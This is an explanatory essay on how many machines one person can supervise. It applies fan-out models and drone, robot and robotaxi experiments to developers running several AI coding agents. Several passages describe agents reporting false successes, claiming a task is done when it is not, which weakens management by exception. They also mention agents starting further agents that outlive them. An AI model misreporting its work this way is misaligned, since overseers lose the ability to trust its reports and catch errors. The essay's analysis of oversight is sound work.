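# Which lessons from supervising vehicle fleets apply to people overseeing many AI agents

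## What it means to supervise a fleet

In supervisory control, a person gives an automatic system its goals, follows its progress and steps in occasionally, while a computer handles the details. Operators of power plants, aircraft and factory robots have worked this way for decades. People who supervise driverless taxis from an office also work this way, and since 2025 so have many software developers, who now run several AI agents at once. An AI agent is a program built on a language model (the technology behind chatbots) that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools, with little human input. Researchers have studied the supervision of several vehicles for much longer than the supervision of several agents, so it matters which of the vehicle findings also apply to agents.

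The engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, traces supervisory control to the 1960s, when signal delays made it hard to steer distant machines by hand. The solution was to send the machine goals, constraints and plans, and have it report what it had done and where it had met difficulties. The name comes from office supervision, and Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare the operator to a manager whose staff turn general directives into detailed actions and then summarize the results. A manager with more capable staff is less involved in the process.

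Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into five steps: plan the task, instruct the computer, monitor how it carries out the instructions, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience to plan better. The supervisor makes small adjustments during monitoring at very short intervals, but uses the lessons to improve planning only at long ones.

A person's span is the number of machines or agents they supervise at once. The fan-out is the largest span at which every machine still performs acceptably, and researchers estimate it with a formula or measure it in experiments. A large span usually depends on management by exception, in which the machines act on their own and the person steps in only when something flags a problem.

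### Two working days

Remote assistance is advice that a person at a distance gives a self-driving vehicle, usually at the vehicle's request, without driving it. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators of self-driving vehicles about their use of it. His office describes the work as supplying approvals or clarifications in difficult or confusing driving situations. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares it to a dispatcher passing information to a human driver.

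At Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, a human assistant's shift might last from 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., on a floor where personal electronic devices are forbidden. She waits in a pool until a vehicle sends a type of request she is certified to handle. Her screen then shows live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D view of what its software perceives, and she can rewind the video to see what led up to the scene. In the example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), she has to work out which lane is closed by an odd arrangement of traffic cones at a construction site. Other requests are simpler, such as checking whether the car is empty or clean. The hardest requests require her to suggest a path around an obstacle. Most exchanges last seconds, after which she returns to the pool and her next request comes from another vehicle.

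A person supervising Waymo's cars remotely can stop very little. According to Waymo's letter to a senator, the software keeps control of the car while it waits for her answer, usually resolves the question before she replies, and can reject her advice. Other firms' practices differ somewhat. A Motional car comes to a safe stop, then sends a proposed plan for a person to approve or replace, and in some situations that person can also direct a car to stop. Tesla lets its operators drive a car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. If nobody answers one of Aurora's trucks, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. These are the firms' own accounts, and the senator was worried about remote driving, so the firms had a reason to stress how little their staff control. But they all describe the same sequence, in which the vehicle sends a request and a person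 responds.

A developer might run four coding agents from agent view, a screen in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. She types four instructions: fix a bug, find out why a test fails only some of the time, review a colleague's change, and make a data-import tool retry after errors. Each instruction starts a session that runs in the background. The screen groups the sessions by status, with "Ready for review" and "Needs input" at the top and "Working" and "Completed" below. A small language model writes a one-line summary for each session.

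After a while the import session moves to "Needs input" with a question about whether the tool should abandon the import or skip the record once the last retry has failed. She types an answer without opening the full session. Another agent needs permission to run a command, and she has to open that session to respond. Meanwhile the bug fix has become a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review before it is merged. She has to read it and decide whether to merge it. The import question comes from *ParallelPilot*, in which Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain a similar dashboard they built, using an invented developer called Amelia.

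The person overseeing agents has much more power to stop things than the remote assistant does. She can end a session at once with a command, refuse a permission, or decline to merge. But an ordinary reply to a working agent waits in a queue instead of interrupting it, and closing the window leaves every session running.

The two jobs also cover different parts of the five-step cycle. The developer plans, instructs, monitors, intervenes and learns, four times over. The remote assistant mostly intervenes, since the rider chooses the destination, the car's software drives and detects trouble, and other staff study the records afterwards.

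Some developers hand part of the cycle to an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents and reports to the developer on their behalf. In Anthropic's agent teams, for example, one lead session distributes the tasks and combines the results, whereas sessions in agent view report only to the user. An orchestrator makes span harder to count, because a developer who talks to one lead with four agents under it follows one conversation but is responsible for the work of five agents.

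### Three jobs under one name

The word "supervising" covers three jobs, and they take up a person's time in different ways.

| Job | What starts it | With robotaxis | With coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering requests | The machine sends a question | Saying which lane the cones close | Saying whether to skip a failed record |
| Watching for trouble | The person looks without a prompt | Spotting a car that has stood still too long | Noticing that a three-minute job has run for ten |
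| Judging finished work | The machine reports that it is done | Confirming that the rider has arrived | Reading a pull request before merging it |

Companies that run vehicle fleets rely on staff mainly to answer requests for help, not to monitor the vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight for its whole duration, while Waymo's assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when internal software assigns it to them. Zoox, another robotaxi firm, comes closest to monitoring. It says its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a request arrives.

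Robotaxi assistants rarely have to judge finished work during a shift. If the rider gets out at the right address and nothing has gone wrong on the way, no expert needs to approve the trip. The firms audit samples of their assistants' answers, but they do this for training, after the trips are over.

With coding agents, the third job becomes central. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* invites developers to "jump in only when Claude needs you", which is management by exception. The same announcement describes early users who send off several ideas and come back to a list of pull requests ready for review. Handling exceptions and reviewing finished work are different workloads. Better agents produce fewer exceptions, but if they also finish more tasks, they create more reviewing, because each finished task needs a review.

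The usual signals don't help much in judging whether an agent's work is right. Long and colleagues use supervisory control theory to divide the supervision of coding agents into coordination (splitting up the work and keeping agents out of each other's way) and monitoring. They list four cues that prompt a developer to step in: a completed task, a request for clarification, an error, and an unexpected delay. A completion signal means there is a result to judge, but it looks the same whether that result is right or wrong.

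Sheridan and Hennessy described a version of this problem in 1984 as one of trust. A supervisor who doubts a machine's reports spends extra time checking its low-level functions, and beyond some point would rather do the task by hand. They add that the operator acts on how trustworthy the machine seems, regardless of how reliable it is. A developer can therefore spend time rereading sound work or approve work that is bad.

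### Where the two kinds of fleet may differ

There are four reasons to suspect that findings about vehicles will fail for agents.

Management by exception, in which a supervisor steps in only when a problem is flagged, depends on failures being visible or reported. A stuck robotaxi blocks a lane in full view, and a passenger can call for help. An AI agent can instead produce a false success, reporting that a task is done when the state of the system shows that it is not. A supervisor who waits for flags will deal with honest failures, in which the agent says that it failed or hands the task to a person, but will miss the false successes. Vehicles can also fail silently, since a car's software can misread traffic cones and send no request for help. The difference between the two depends on how often each kind of machine fails this way and how soon anyone notices.

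The remote assistant looks through cameras, which show the street regardless of how the driving software interprets it, whereas the summaries in agent view draw on the session's own output. Sheridan and Hennessy recommended that a supervisor have both a direct view of the details and a condensed one that passes through "an honest and trustworthy broker". The developer has both, because she can open the full transcript with a keystroke, but the summaries save time only if she can usually leave the transcript closed.

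Supervision also takes review time, which is the time a person needs to establish that a finished result is right. Someone looking at a row of traffic cones can often tell within seconds which lane they close. But to tell whether a bug fix is correct, a reviewer may have to understand the code about as well as its author did, and checking the fix can then take as long as writing it. In that case, a fifth agent mainly adds unreviewed work.

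Speed doesn't clearly separate AI agents from cars, because a car's software also reacts faster than any person, and the firms leave collision avoidance entirely to it. But a car still moves through a city at the pace of traffic. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that a continuously running agent acts between human observations. The agent may have made the decisions that led to a problem long before anyone notices it, and perhaps while nobody was watching.

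The last suspected difference is that no physical limits apply to deploying agents, so within an afternoon a person's fleet can grow too large for them to supervise. An operator who wants another robotaxi has to buy it, equip it and find somewhere to park it, which leaves time to think about staffing. In agent view, every prompt typed into the main input starts a new session, and the closest thing to a limit is the user's subscription quota. A counter elsewhere in Claude Code shows how many sessions are waiting for an answer, and it displays "99+" for any number above 99. Foster adds that agents may start further agents that keep running after the original ones have stopped.

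Other large differences favour software. A coding agent with an unanswered question can wait overnight, usually causing only a delay, whereas a waiting car may be stopped in traffic with a passenger inside. A developer can also copy a project so that several agents work on it without touching each other's files, or branch off from a session to try another approach while keeping the original. Both agent sessions and drives leave records, and Waymo trains its assistants on playbacks of real events. But a playback only shows what happened, while a developer can return to an earlier state and have the agent redo the work.

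She can often undo it, too. Claude Code saves the state of the files before each prompt, and the user can restore the code, the conversation or both to any of the 100 most recent saves. Rewinding does not reverse changes that an agent made through shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), nor most edits by helper agents that the session started. Version control, the system in which programmers keep the history of their code, can reverse some of these changes, but neither method can undo a sent email. Foster therefore wants systems to separate reversible actions from irreversible ones and to require a stronger justification for irreversible ones. Speed matters less when an action is reversible, because a mistake that someone notices late does little lasting harm if one command can reverse it and nothing else has come to depend on it.

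### When a lesson transfers

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or roughly 43 vehicles per person. That ratio is not evidence that a developer can run 43 agents, because it depends on how rarely a car needs an answer, how few seconds the answer takes, and the fact that nobody has to approve finished trips. It is also not strictly a span of control, since the assistants work from a shared pool and none of them is assigned a fixed set of 43 cars.

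Matching numbers can be just as misleading. Suppose a drone operator can manage at most four drones and a developer at most four agents. The operator may have reached the limit because requests arrive together and some drones have to wait. The developer may have reached it because she can properly read only four pull requests a day. A faster way to answer requests would help the operator but do almost nothing for the developer, who needs results that are easier to check.

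A lesson from vehicle fleets applies to AI agents when the same mechanism is at work in both, even if the numbers differ. For example, machines lose time when they need a person who is busy with another machine. This finding depends on one person overseeing several machines that need help at times nobody can schedule. A developer with four agents is in the same position, so the lesson should carry over, although waiting may do less harm. A lesson that relies on machines flagging their own trouble applies only where agents do so about as dependably as vehicles. The best evidence that a lesson transfers comes from changing the supposed cause. If shorter interruptions let one person handle more drones, they should also let one person handle more agents. If they do not, something else is limiting how many agents a person can handle.

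## How many machines one person can handle, in theory

A person can look after several machines only if each machine can run unattended for a while. The neglect time is how long the person can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The interaction time is how long the person must spend on a machine each time it needs attention. These two times give a first estimate of the fan-out, which is the number of machines one person can handle.

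Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive the estimate by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time. Suppose a robot runs alone for three minutes and then needs one minute of attention. While it runs, the person has time for three one-minute interactions with other robots. Counting the first robot, that makes four. With FO for fan-out, NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time, the formula is:

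FO = NT/IT + 1

One person can't handle a fifth robot, because five interactions take five minutes and each robot's cycle lasts only four. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* derives the same formula from the share of a person's attention that one robot takes up, IT/(IT + NT). In this example the share is a quarter, so four robots take up all of the person's attention.

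*Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, uses a slightly different version, FO = AT/IT, where AT (activity time) is how long a robot makes effective progress after a command, before it stops or the user gives it a new one. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time because neglect time was hard to measure. At first they placed simulated robots at random in a maze and timed how long each ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently too long, because real users saw dead ends coming and redirected robots before they got stuck. Users also gave short, safe goals to robots they didn't trust.

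The two versions differ in how they count a robot that keeps working while the person deals with it. If O is the share of the interaction time (IT) during which the robot is active, and NT is the neglect time, then the activity time (AT) is O × IT + NT and the fan-out is NT/IT + O. A car moves while its driver steers, so O is 1. Its neglect time is close to zero, so the fan-out is about 1, and a person can drive only one car at a time. A factory robot stands still during setup, so O is 0, but its fan-out is high because it may run for months after a day of setup. The "plus one" in the first formula is the machine the person is dealing with.

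Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts. The person monitors the robots and selects the one that needs attention, switches context by recalling that robot's goals and problems, solves the problem, and gives the command. The first two parts take longer as the fleet grows, so measuring interaction time with one robot underestimates it for a fleet of ten. Studies also differ in which parts they include. Estimates of how many automated vehicles one person can supervise range from 2 to 12, and *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* attributes this inconsistency largely to studies that mixed monitoring with interaction.

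### When machines have to wait

The formula describes a perfect schedule in which robots need attention one after another and the person always notices. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add wait time (WT), which is how long a machine in need of attention goes without it:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

They split wait time into two terms. A machine may wait in a queue because a person can solve only one complex problem at a time, or it may wait because the person hasn't noticed its problem. If the robots in the first example wait half a minute in the queue and another half-minute unnoticed, the fan-out drops from 4 to 2.5. The two kinds of waiting need different remedies, since answering faster shortens the queue but doesn't help people notice problems. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, adding the measured waits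 lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, and unnoticed problems accounted for most of the waiting.

The formula counts all the time a machine spends waiting as time the person spent on that machine. That is reasonable when the person hasn't noticed a problem, because they may be doing nothing useful. But when a machine waits in a queue, the person is serving another machine, and the formula counts that time twice, once as waiting and once as the other machine's interaction time. It is therefore a better guide to how many machines can perform acceptably than to how much work the person gets through. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction.

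Even without waiting, a supervisor who takes on the full fan-out has a utilisation of 100%, meaning that tasks fill all of their working time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse above 70% utilisation. To stay within that limit, a person can take on at most 0.7 times the fan-out, which in the first example means two robots instead of four.

Queueing theory helps explain why a little extra work can greatly lengthen waits when a supervisor is already busy. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models people reviewing the output of AI systems. The average wait is proportional to utilisation/(1 − utilisation), which is 1 at 50% utilisation, 2.3 at 70%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. This formula has no threshold at 70%, so the 70% limit comes from observing people. The model assumes that new work keeps arriving however long the queue gets. In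 a fleet of four, at most three machines can be waiting while the person serves the fourth, so waits rise less steeply than the model predicts.

How much waiting matters depends on the machine. Some models require the person to be free whenever a neglect time runs out, as when a drone is about to fly into a danger zone. In others the machine can stop and wait, like a maze robot that has run into a wall, and the fan-out no longer limits the size of the fleet. Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, finds that when task lengths vary or the robots differ, the largest manageable team is at least as big as the formula predicts. A likely reason is that with irregular timing, every robot is sometimes running at once and the person has nothing to do. An extra robot fills some of those gaps, but then there is more often a robot standing still.

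AI agents can usually wait, and some can keep working in the meantime. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. An agent that lacks information can search existing records, ask the person, or carry on with the parts of its task that don't depend on the answer. It can also carry on while its question is pending, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. If an agent has ten minutes of other work left and the answer comes after eight, the wait doesn't delay it. For this reason, an agent with more independent work can be better off asking sooner, which adds to the demand on the person.

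Wang and colleagues also prove that no ranking based on each agent's situation alone gives the best order for answering questions, because the best choice also depends on what else is waiting. They therefore propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In synthetic tests, it reduced the total penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

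### The formula with agents in it

In a hypothetical example, a developer spends four minutes briefing a coding agent, which then works alone for 40 minutes. The formula gives a fan-out of 40/4 + 1 = 11, so ten agents are working while she briefs the eleventh.

That calculation leaves out the time she spends reviewing results. If each result takes 16 minutes to review, she spends 20 minutes on every task, and the fan-out is 40/20 + 1, or 3. If a new model does the same work ten times faster, the agent finishes in four minutes, but the briefing and review take as long as before, so the fan-out falls to 4/20 + 1, or 1.2.

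| | Agent works alone | Developer's time per task | Fan-out | Most results per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing only | 40 minutes | 4 minutes | 11 | 15, unreviewed |
| Briefing and review | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 | 3, reviewed |
| The same with a faster agent | 4 minutes | 20 minutes | 1.2 | 3, reviewed |

The last column doesn't depend on how long the agent runs. Each agent delivers one result per cycle of NT + IT, so a fleet at its full fan-out delivers FO/(NT + IT) results per unit of time, which simplifies to 1/IT. If IT is 20 minutes, the fleet delivers three results an hour, or about two at 70% utilisation.

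A developer who runs only one agent does benefit from the faster one, which gives her 2.5 reviewed results an hour instead of one. But she is then busy for 20 of every 24 minutes, so a second agent can add at most half a result an hour. A fan-out of 1.2 means that little more than one agent takes up all her time.

She can exceed three results an hour if she doesn't read them. If she spends an hour only briefing agents, she can start 15 tasks, but their results will take four hours to review. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, waiting time grows without bound when work keeps arriving at least as fast as people can process it, as it would if she continued this way.

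Review misses some mistakes, which come back as extra work. If one result in ten comes back and takes an hour to repair, the developer's average time per task rises from 20 to 26 minutes, and the most she can deliver falls from 3 results an hour to 2.3. According to Bartolucci and Vivo, AI assistance reduces the demand on people only if the review time plus the expected repair time is less than the time the task takes by hand, however fast the AI writes its draft.

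Even when that condition holds, the queue can get longer. In one of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, reviewing a draft takes half an hour and 15% of drafts later come back for correction, so the average task needs 51 minutes of human time. But an occasional long repair holds up everything behind it, so tasks wait longer than they would under manual work unless doing everything by hand would keep the team busy more than about 76% of the time.

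### Autonomy and speed

A robotaxi's neglect time ends when the car meets a situation it can't resolve alone. Better driving software makes these situations rarer, so more autonomy means a longer neglect time. Finishing a trip doesn't end it, since the car can go on to the next passenger without anyone's approval. Driving faster would bring the next difficult situation sooner, but traffic limits how fast a car can go.

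An agent's neglect time ends when the agent needs help or when it finishes its task and the work needs review. Neglect time therefore can't exceed the time the task takes, which is the amount of work divided by the agent's speed. Greater autonomy brings an agent closer to this maximum because it stops to ask fewer questions, but working faster lowers the maximum because the task ends sooner.

Olsen and Wood's maze experiments show both effects. The researchers gave people more robots than they could use and measured fan-out as the average number of active robots. Fan-out was 1.5 with robots that stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 with robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 with robots that planned a route around them. In a separate test with the simplest robots, tripling the speed cut fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, so people couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time.

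Once an agent can finish its task without help, more autonomy lengthens the neglect time only if the developer assigns bigger tasks, which usually produce more to read. Suppose the task in the example doubles to 80 minutes of agent work and the review doubles to 32 minutes. The fan-out is then 80/36 + 1, or about 3.2, up from 3. If review time keeps growing in proportion to the task, the fan-out can't exceed 3.5, because the only saving comes from spreading the four-minute briefing over more work. To raise the fan-out much further, the developer needs results that take less time to check per minute of agent work.

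A high fan-out is also not worth pursuing for its own sake. Olsen and Goodrich point out that just slowing a robot down can lengthen its neglect time. Slowing the fast agent tenfold would bring the developer's fan-out back from 1.2 to 3 without producing any more results.

### Where the assumptions fail

The basic formula assumes identical machines that work independently. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if none can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. Coding agents often violate the second condition. If two agents change the same part of a program, accepting one agent's result can make the other's out of date, and the developer then has to send the outdated one back. Her interaction time per task then depends on what the other agents are doing.

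For fleets of different machines, Crandall and colleagues replace the formula with a test. A team is feasible only if each machine's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others. Suppose a developer has one agent that runs for 40 minutes and then needs 20 minutes of her time, and another that runs for five minutes and needs two. The pair fails the test because the second agent will need her while she is still reading the first one's result. But even if neither ever waited, they would occupy only about 62% of her time. Such a delay might mean losing a drone, but here it usually means only that the quick agent sits idle for 15 minutes, so the test is too strict for agents.

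The formula also leaves out false alarms, in which a machine calls for attention it doesn't need. Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) added them in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, and the predicted fan-out dropped significantly in all their experiments with humanoid soccer robots. An AI agent that asks for permission to run a harmless command uses up attention in the same way.

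The opposite error, when a machine needs attention but gives no sign of it, is a bigger problem for the formula. Olsen and Goodrich treat neglect time as how long a person can ignore a robot before its declining effectiveness falls below a minimum level. To find that point, someone has to know how well the robot is doing at the moment, and they warn that such measures can be very wrong. For example, a robot may be rapidly approaching its target while heading into a dead end that it will have to back out of.

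Olsen and Wood could mostly avoid this problem. Their simulated robots never crashed, and a moving robot always got closer to its current goal, so they could count any moving robot as active. They concede that a more intelligent robot, which has to balance progress against avoiding obstacles, can get into loops and deadlocks that an observer can't always detect. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every successful search finds the right answer and that it is always clear when a search has succeeded.

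An agent that has gone wrong can keep "moving" in Olsen and Wood's sense, writing code and running commands. Suppose the 40-minute agent misunderstands its task after five minutes, works another 35, and then reports success. Its real neglect time is five minutes, which with a four-minute briefing gives a fan-out of 2.25. A developer who relies on the agent's reports will measure 40 minutes and calculate a fan-out of 11. If the agent never asks for help and always reports success, the developer can give it ever longer tasks, and the calculated fan-out rises without limit. That figure is meaningless because it is based on how long the agent goes without reporting a problem instead of how long it works properly.

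Adding wait time to the fan-out calculation helps only if somebody knows about the failure. An evaluator who knows will count the wait from minute five, even if the developer hasn't noticed the problem. If the developer never notices, the wait never ends and the fan-out falls towards 1. An evaluator who doesn't know about the failure would calculate a fan-out of 11 for the same agent. Cummings and Mitchell could measure unnoticed problems because their simulator recorded the state of every drone. A developer at work has no such record and has to build one by reviewing the results.

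Skipping the review also makes the fan-out look better. Without those 16 minutes, the interaction time returns to four minutes and the fan-out to 11. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, note that a shorter interaction isn't always more efficient, so they also consider how well a robot performs during and after it. If one unreviewed result in five is wrong, the developer with 11 agents passes on three bad results an hour without knowing which ones they are.

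The last assumption is that everyone knows what level of performance is acceptable. In Crandall and colleagues' analysis, this threshold determines the neglect time, and a stricter threshold requires the person to return sooner. For a robot crossing a maze, the threshold can be a minimum speed towards the goal. A half-finished program has no comparable score, so in practice the developer sets the threshold by how carefully she reads the result. If she spends six minutes on each review instead of 16, her fan-out rises from 3 to 5, and she can approve six results an hour instead of three.

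That standard can slip when she is busy. Bartolucci and Vivo work out how a rational reviewer would divide limited time among drafts that look more or less risky. The reviewer checks a draft only if the apparent probability of an error is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of a reviewer's time / (effectiveness of review × cost of a missed error)

A reviewer's time is more valuable when the queue is long, because each minute of checking delays everything behind it. In one calculation, risky drafts become more common and the chance of error needed to justify reading a draft rises from about 11% to 33%, so drafts with a 25% chance of error are no longer read. If a developer takes on more agents and reads their work less closely, her interaction time falls, and the larger fleet then counts as manageable under the formula.

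### Models with an upper bound

Several newer models address part of this problem by splitting neglect time into components. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can operate by itself from how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound, the potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the gap between the two times grows. In the paper's study, the two most common older models both overestimated the fan-out people achieved.

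A follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed the improvement in a new test setting. It also found that the new model stays bounded after researchers calibrate it for measurement error, while the older models have no bound. The original formula is unbounded because NT/IT + 1 grows without limit as the interaction time approaches zero.

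The distinction explains why Olsen and Wood saw users redirect robots that could have run for longer. It also separates two mistakes a developer can make. If she interrupts a capable agent every ten minutes, her fan-out by the original formula is 3.5, although the agent's ability would allow 11. If she leaves an agent alone for 40 minutes when it works properly for only five, she wastes the other 35. With a maze robot, she learns from the second mistake because she finds the robot standing against a wall and trusts it less next time. If an agent only appears to have succeeded, she may trust it more. The bounded model can represent this error, but researchers must still find out how long the agent works properly, which requires someone to check its results.

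*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) extends the model to commands that address a whole group. Across three experiments, how many robots a person could handle depended on how well the robots' capability matched the way the person divided attention, not on autonomy alone. The largest fleets required group commands, but these made it harder for the operator to observe and direct individual robots. A developer who works through an orchestrator faces a similar trade-off.

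## What simulator and field experiments with drones and robots found

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one person supervised four identical simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones took off with their targets and routes already planned. The person followed their progress, changed the plan when something unexpected happened, and answered occasional questions from a simulated commander. Twelve people took part, most of them officers or officer cadets. After up to two hours of training, each ran two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13.

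The researchers tested four versions of the display that helped people schedule the drones' tasks, with three people on each version. The plainest version listed the schedule as a table, and another drew it as coloured timelines. A more active version also highlighted periods when several drones would need the person at the same time, and suggested moving a deadline. The most automated version used management by exception, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

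Cummings and Mitchell used mouse clicks and the simulator's records to work out why each drone had waited. Solving a drone's problem took 82 seconds on average. If the person then turned straight to another drone that already needed help, the second drone's delay counted as queueing, which averaged 35 seconds. If a drone needed help while the person was doing nothing, the researchers assumed that the person hadn't noticed, and these delays averaged 264 seconds. Typically, the person had forgotten to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or had let a drone fly into a danger zone. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

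Inactivity is an imperfect sign that someone hasn't noticed a problem. It would wrongly include a person who was studying the screen without clicking, and miss a person who was busy with one drone and unaware of trouble with another. But the gap between 264 and 35 seconds is large, and the results from the harder sessions fit the same pattern.

Including the waits from the harder sessions lowered the predicted capacity by 36% under management by exception and by up to 67% with the other displays. The computer did the arming and firing, but the person still had to notice when a route or schedule needed changing. People using the display that gave advice fixated on perfecting the schedule, although fixing one conflict sometimes created another, while drones that needed help waited. With three people per version, the differences between displays are weak evidence, but a developer's dashboard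 could cause the same fixation if it keeps suggesting small improvements to the plan.

These capacities were calculated with a formula, and the percentages show how much the result changes when the formula includes waiting. Everyone in the experiment supervised exactly four drones, so the percentages don't show at what number of drones performance would have broken down.

### Giving people more robots than they can use

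Olsen and Wood came closer to observing a limit. They had people direct 18 robots through a maze to find and touch ten targets. Ideally they would have added robots until the task stopped getting done faster, but that takes many trials at every fleet size, so they estimated fan-out by counting how many robots each person kept moving on average. Some early participants collected their payment without really trying, so the researchers switched to races in which eight people competed for cash prizes. Fan-out then became higher and more uniform.

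To test their formula, the researchers needed the interaction time, which is hard to observe because most of it is spent thinking. They therefore calculated it by dividing the activity time by the measured fan-out. All three types of robot had the same controls, so if the formula was right, the calculated interaction time should have been the same for each. In the first races it was, within statistical error. Thinning out the obstacles raised the fan-out of the robots that planned their own routes from 5.1 to 9.1 without significantly changing their interaction time. A smaller screen that forced people to scroll increased the interaction time by 25% to 46%, as expected with a worse interface.

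The data didn't fit the formula in two situations. With the simplest robots on the small screen, fan-out was barely above 1, and the calculated interaction time was higher than for the other types. People were so busy steering a single robot that they hardly planned. When Olsen and Wood increased the speed of the robots that bounced off obstacles, fan-out dropped from 4.4 to 1.6 and the calculated interaction time dropped by more than a quarter. In the formula, interaction time is fixed by the interface, but people probably took less time to choose between robots and switch context when fewer were active.

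Fan-out can also be low because there isn't enough work. In early tests all the robots started in one corner, where only a few could reach unexplored ground, so the others stood idle. Olsen and Wood had to spread the robots around the edge of the maze to measure the person's limits. Similarly, a developer may run only three agents because the project has only three independent tasks.

Crandall and Cummings varied the size of the fleet. Twelve people each directed two, four, six and eight simulated robots in separate eight-minute missions. The robots carried objects out of a maze, and any robot still inside when time ran out was lost. To pick up an object, the person had to find a given city on a map, a task that stood in for inspecting a camera image. The number of objects collected rose with fleet size up to six robots and then levelled off, but people lost more robots with six or eight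 than with two or four. People did best overall with four to six robots.

None of the existing formulas predicted that range consistently. The basic formula gave higher answers when the data came from larger teams, because the neglect time changed with team size. People with two robots kept adjusting their routes, while people with eight mostly left the robots alone until they arrived. The version with wait times gave steadier answers, but they were lower than the number of robots people managed. Cummings and Mitchell offer that version as an upper limit, so this suggests that the reductions they calculated may be too large. The change in neglect time also means that watching a developer with two agents may be a poor guide to how the same developer would handle eight.

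People may use more robots than they can manage. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) examined a similar experiment with 16 participants. Those with eight robots could have left two outside and scored about as well as with six, but only three people did so. The others tended to send in too many, then spend the last minute pulling out robots that were carrying nothing.

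The researchers then tried having a computer work out which robot the person should attend to next. Their model predicted a clear gain, but in a second experiment with 12 people, scores did not differ significantly whether the computer chose the robot, recommended one, or left the choice to the person. When the computer chose, people spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot, partly because they had to work out what was going on with it, whereas someone who picks a robot has often already begun to think about its problem.

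### One commander, a hundred vehicles

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested much larger fleets in a program called OFFSET. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the program's final field exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell. One commander at a time directed small drones and ground robots that searched the town for hostile devices, information and a high-value target, all represented by printed tags.

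The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town with the vehicles in it. The team had prepared a mission plan, and the commander could start each phase with a single command. To improvise, the commander chose a group manoeuvre, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software then picked suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. In an Oregon State University interview, *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares this to a quarterback who selects a play and adjusts it slightly. Adams also credits the vehicles' ability to solve routine problems alone. For example, a drone with a low battery could call in its own replacement.

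On the day official visitors came, the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated ones, and the commander went on to deploy 103 different vehicles. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had about 80 to 90 real vehicles and between 30 and 125 simulated ones. The job was easier than these numbers suggest because the simulated vehicles always carried out their orders, while the real ones sometimes failed to.

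Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Only 3.2% of about 12,000 estimates were above the threshold for overload, although estimates crossed it at least once in eight of the 12 recorded shifts. On the visitors' day, the share above the threshold was 16% while the visitors watched and 5% afterwards, and the longest unbroken overload lasted just over three and a half minutes.

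These figures have a serious gap in their estimates of visual workload. No eye tracker fitted the headset, so the researchers used an average from a model of a different task. The estimates therefore can't show when the display gave a commander too much to take in, and one of the commanders considered visual demands the largest part of the job. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced the missing or bad readings with random values based on the good ones. There were only two commanders, and both had helped build the system since 2017. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and walked among the disabled drones to revive them.

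The result depended on the commander not managing vehicles one by one. Commanders could still give orders to a single vehicle, but their workload tended to rise when they built their own manoeuvres, especially if they named the vehicles to use. Launching the prepared plan hardly changed their workload, according to Adams. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) describes the same pattern elsewhere. Workload climbs steeply with the size of the swarm when people control robots individually, but it can stay constant when commands address the whole group. In one foraging task, people gave about the same number of instructions whatever the swarm's size.

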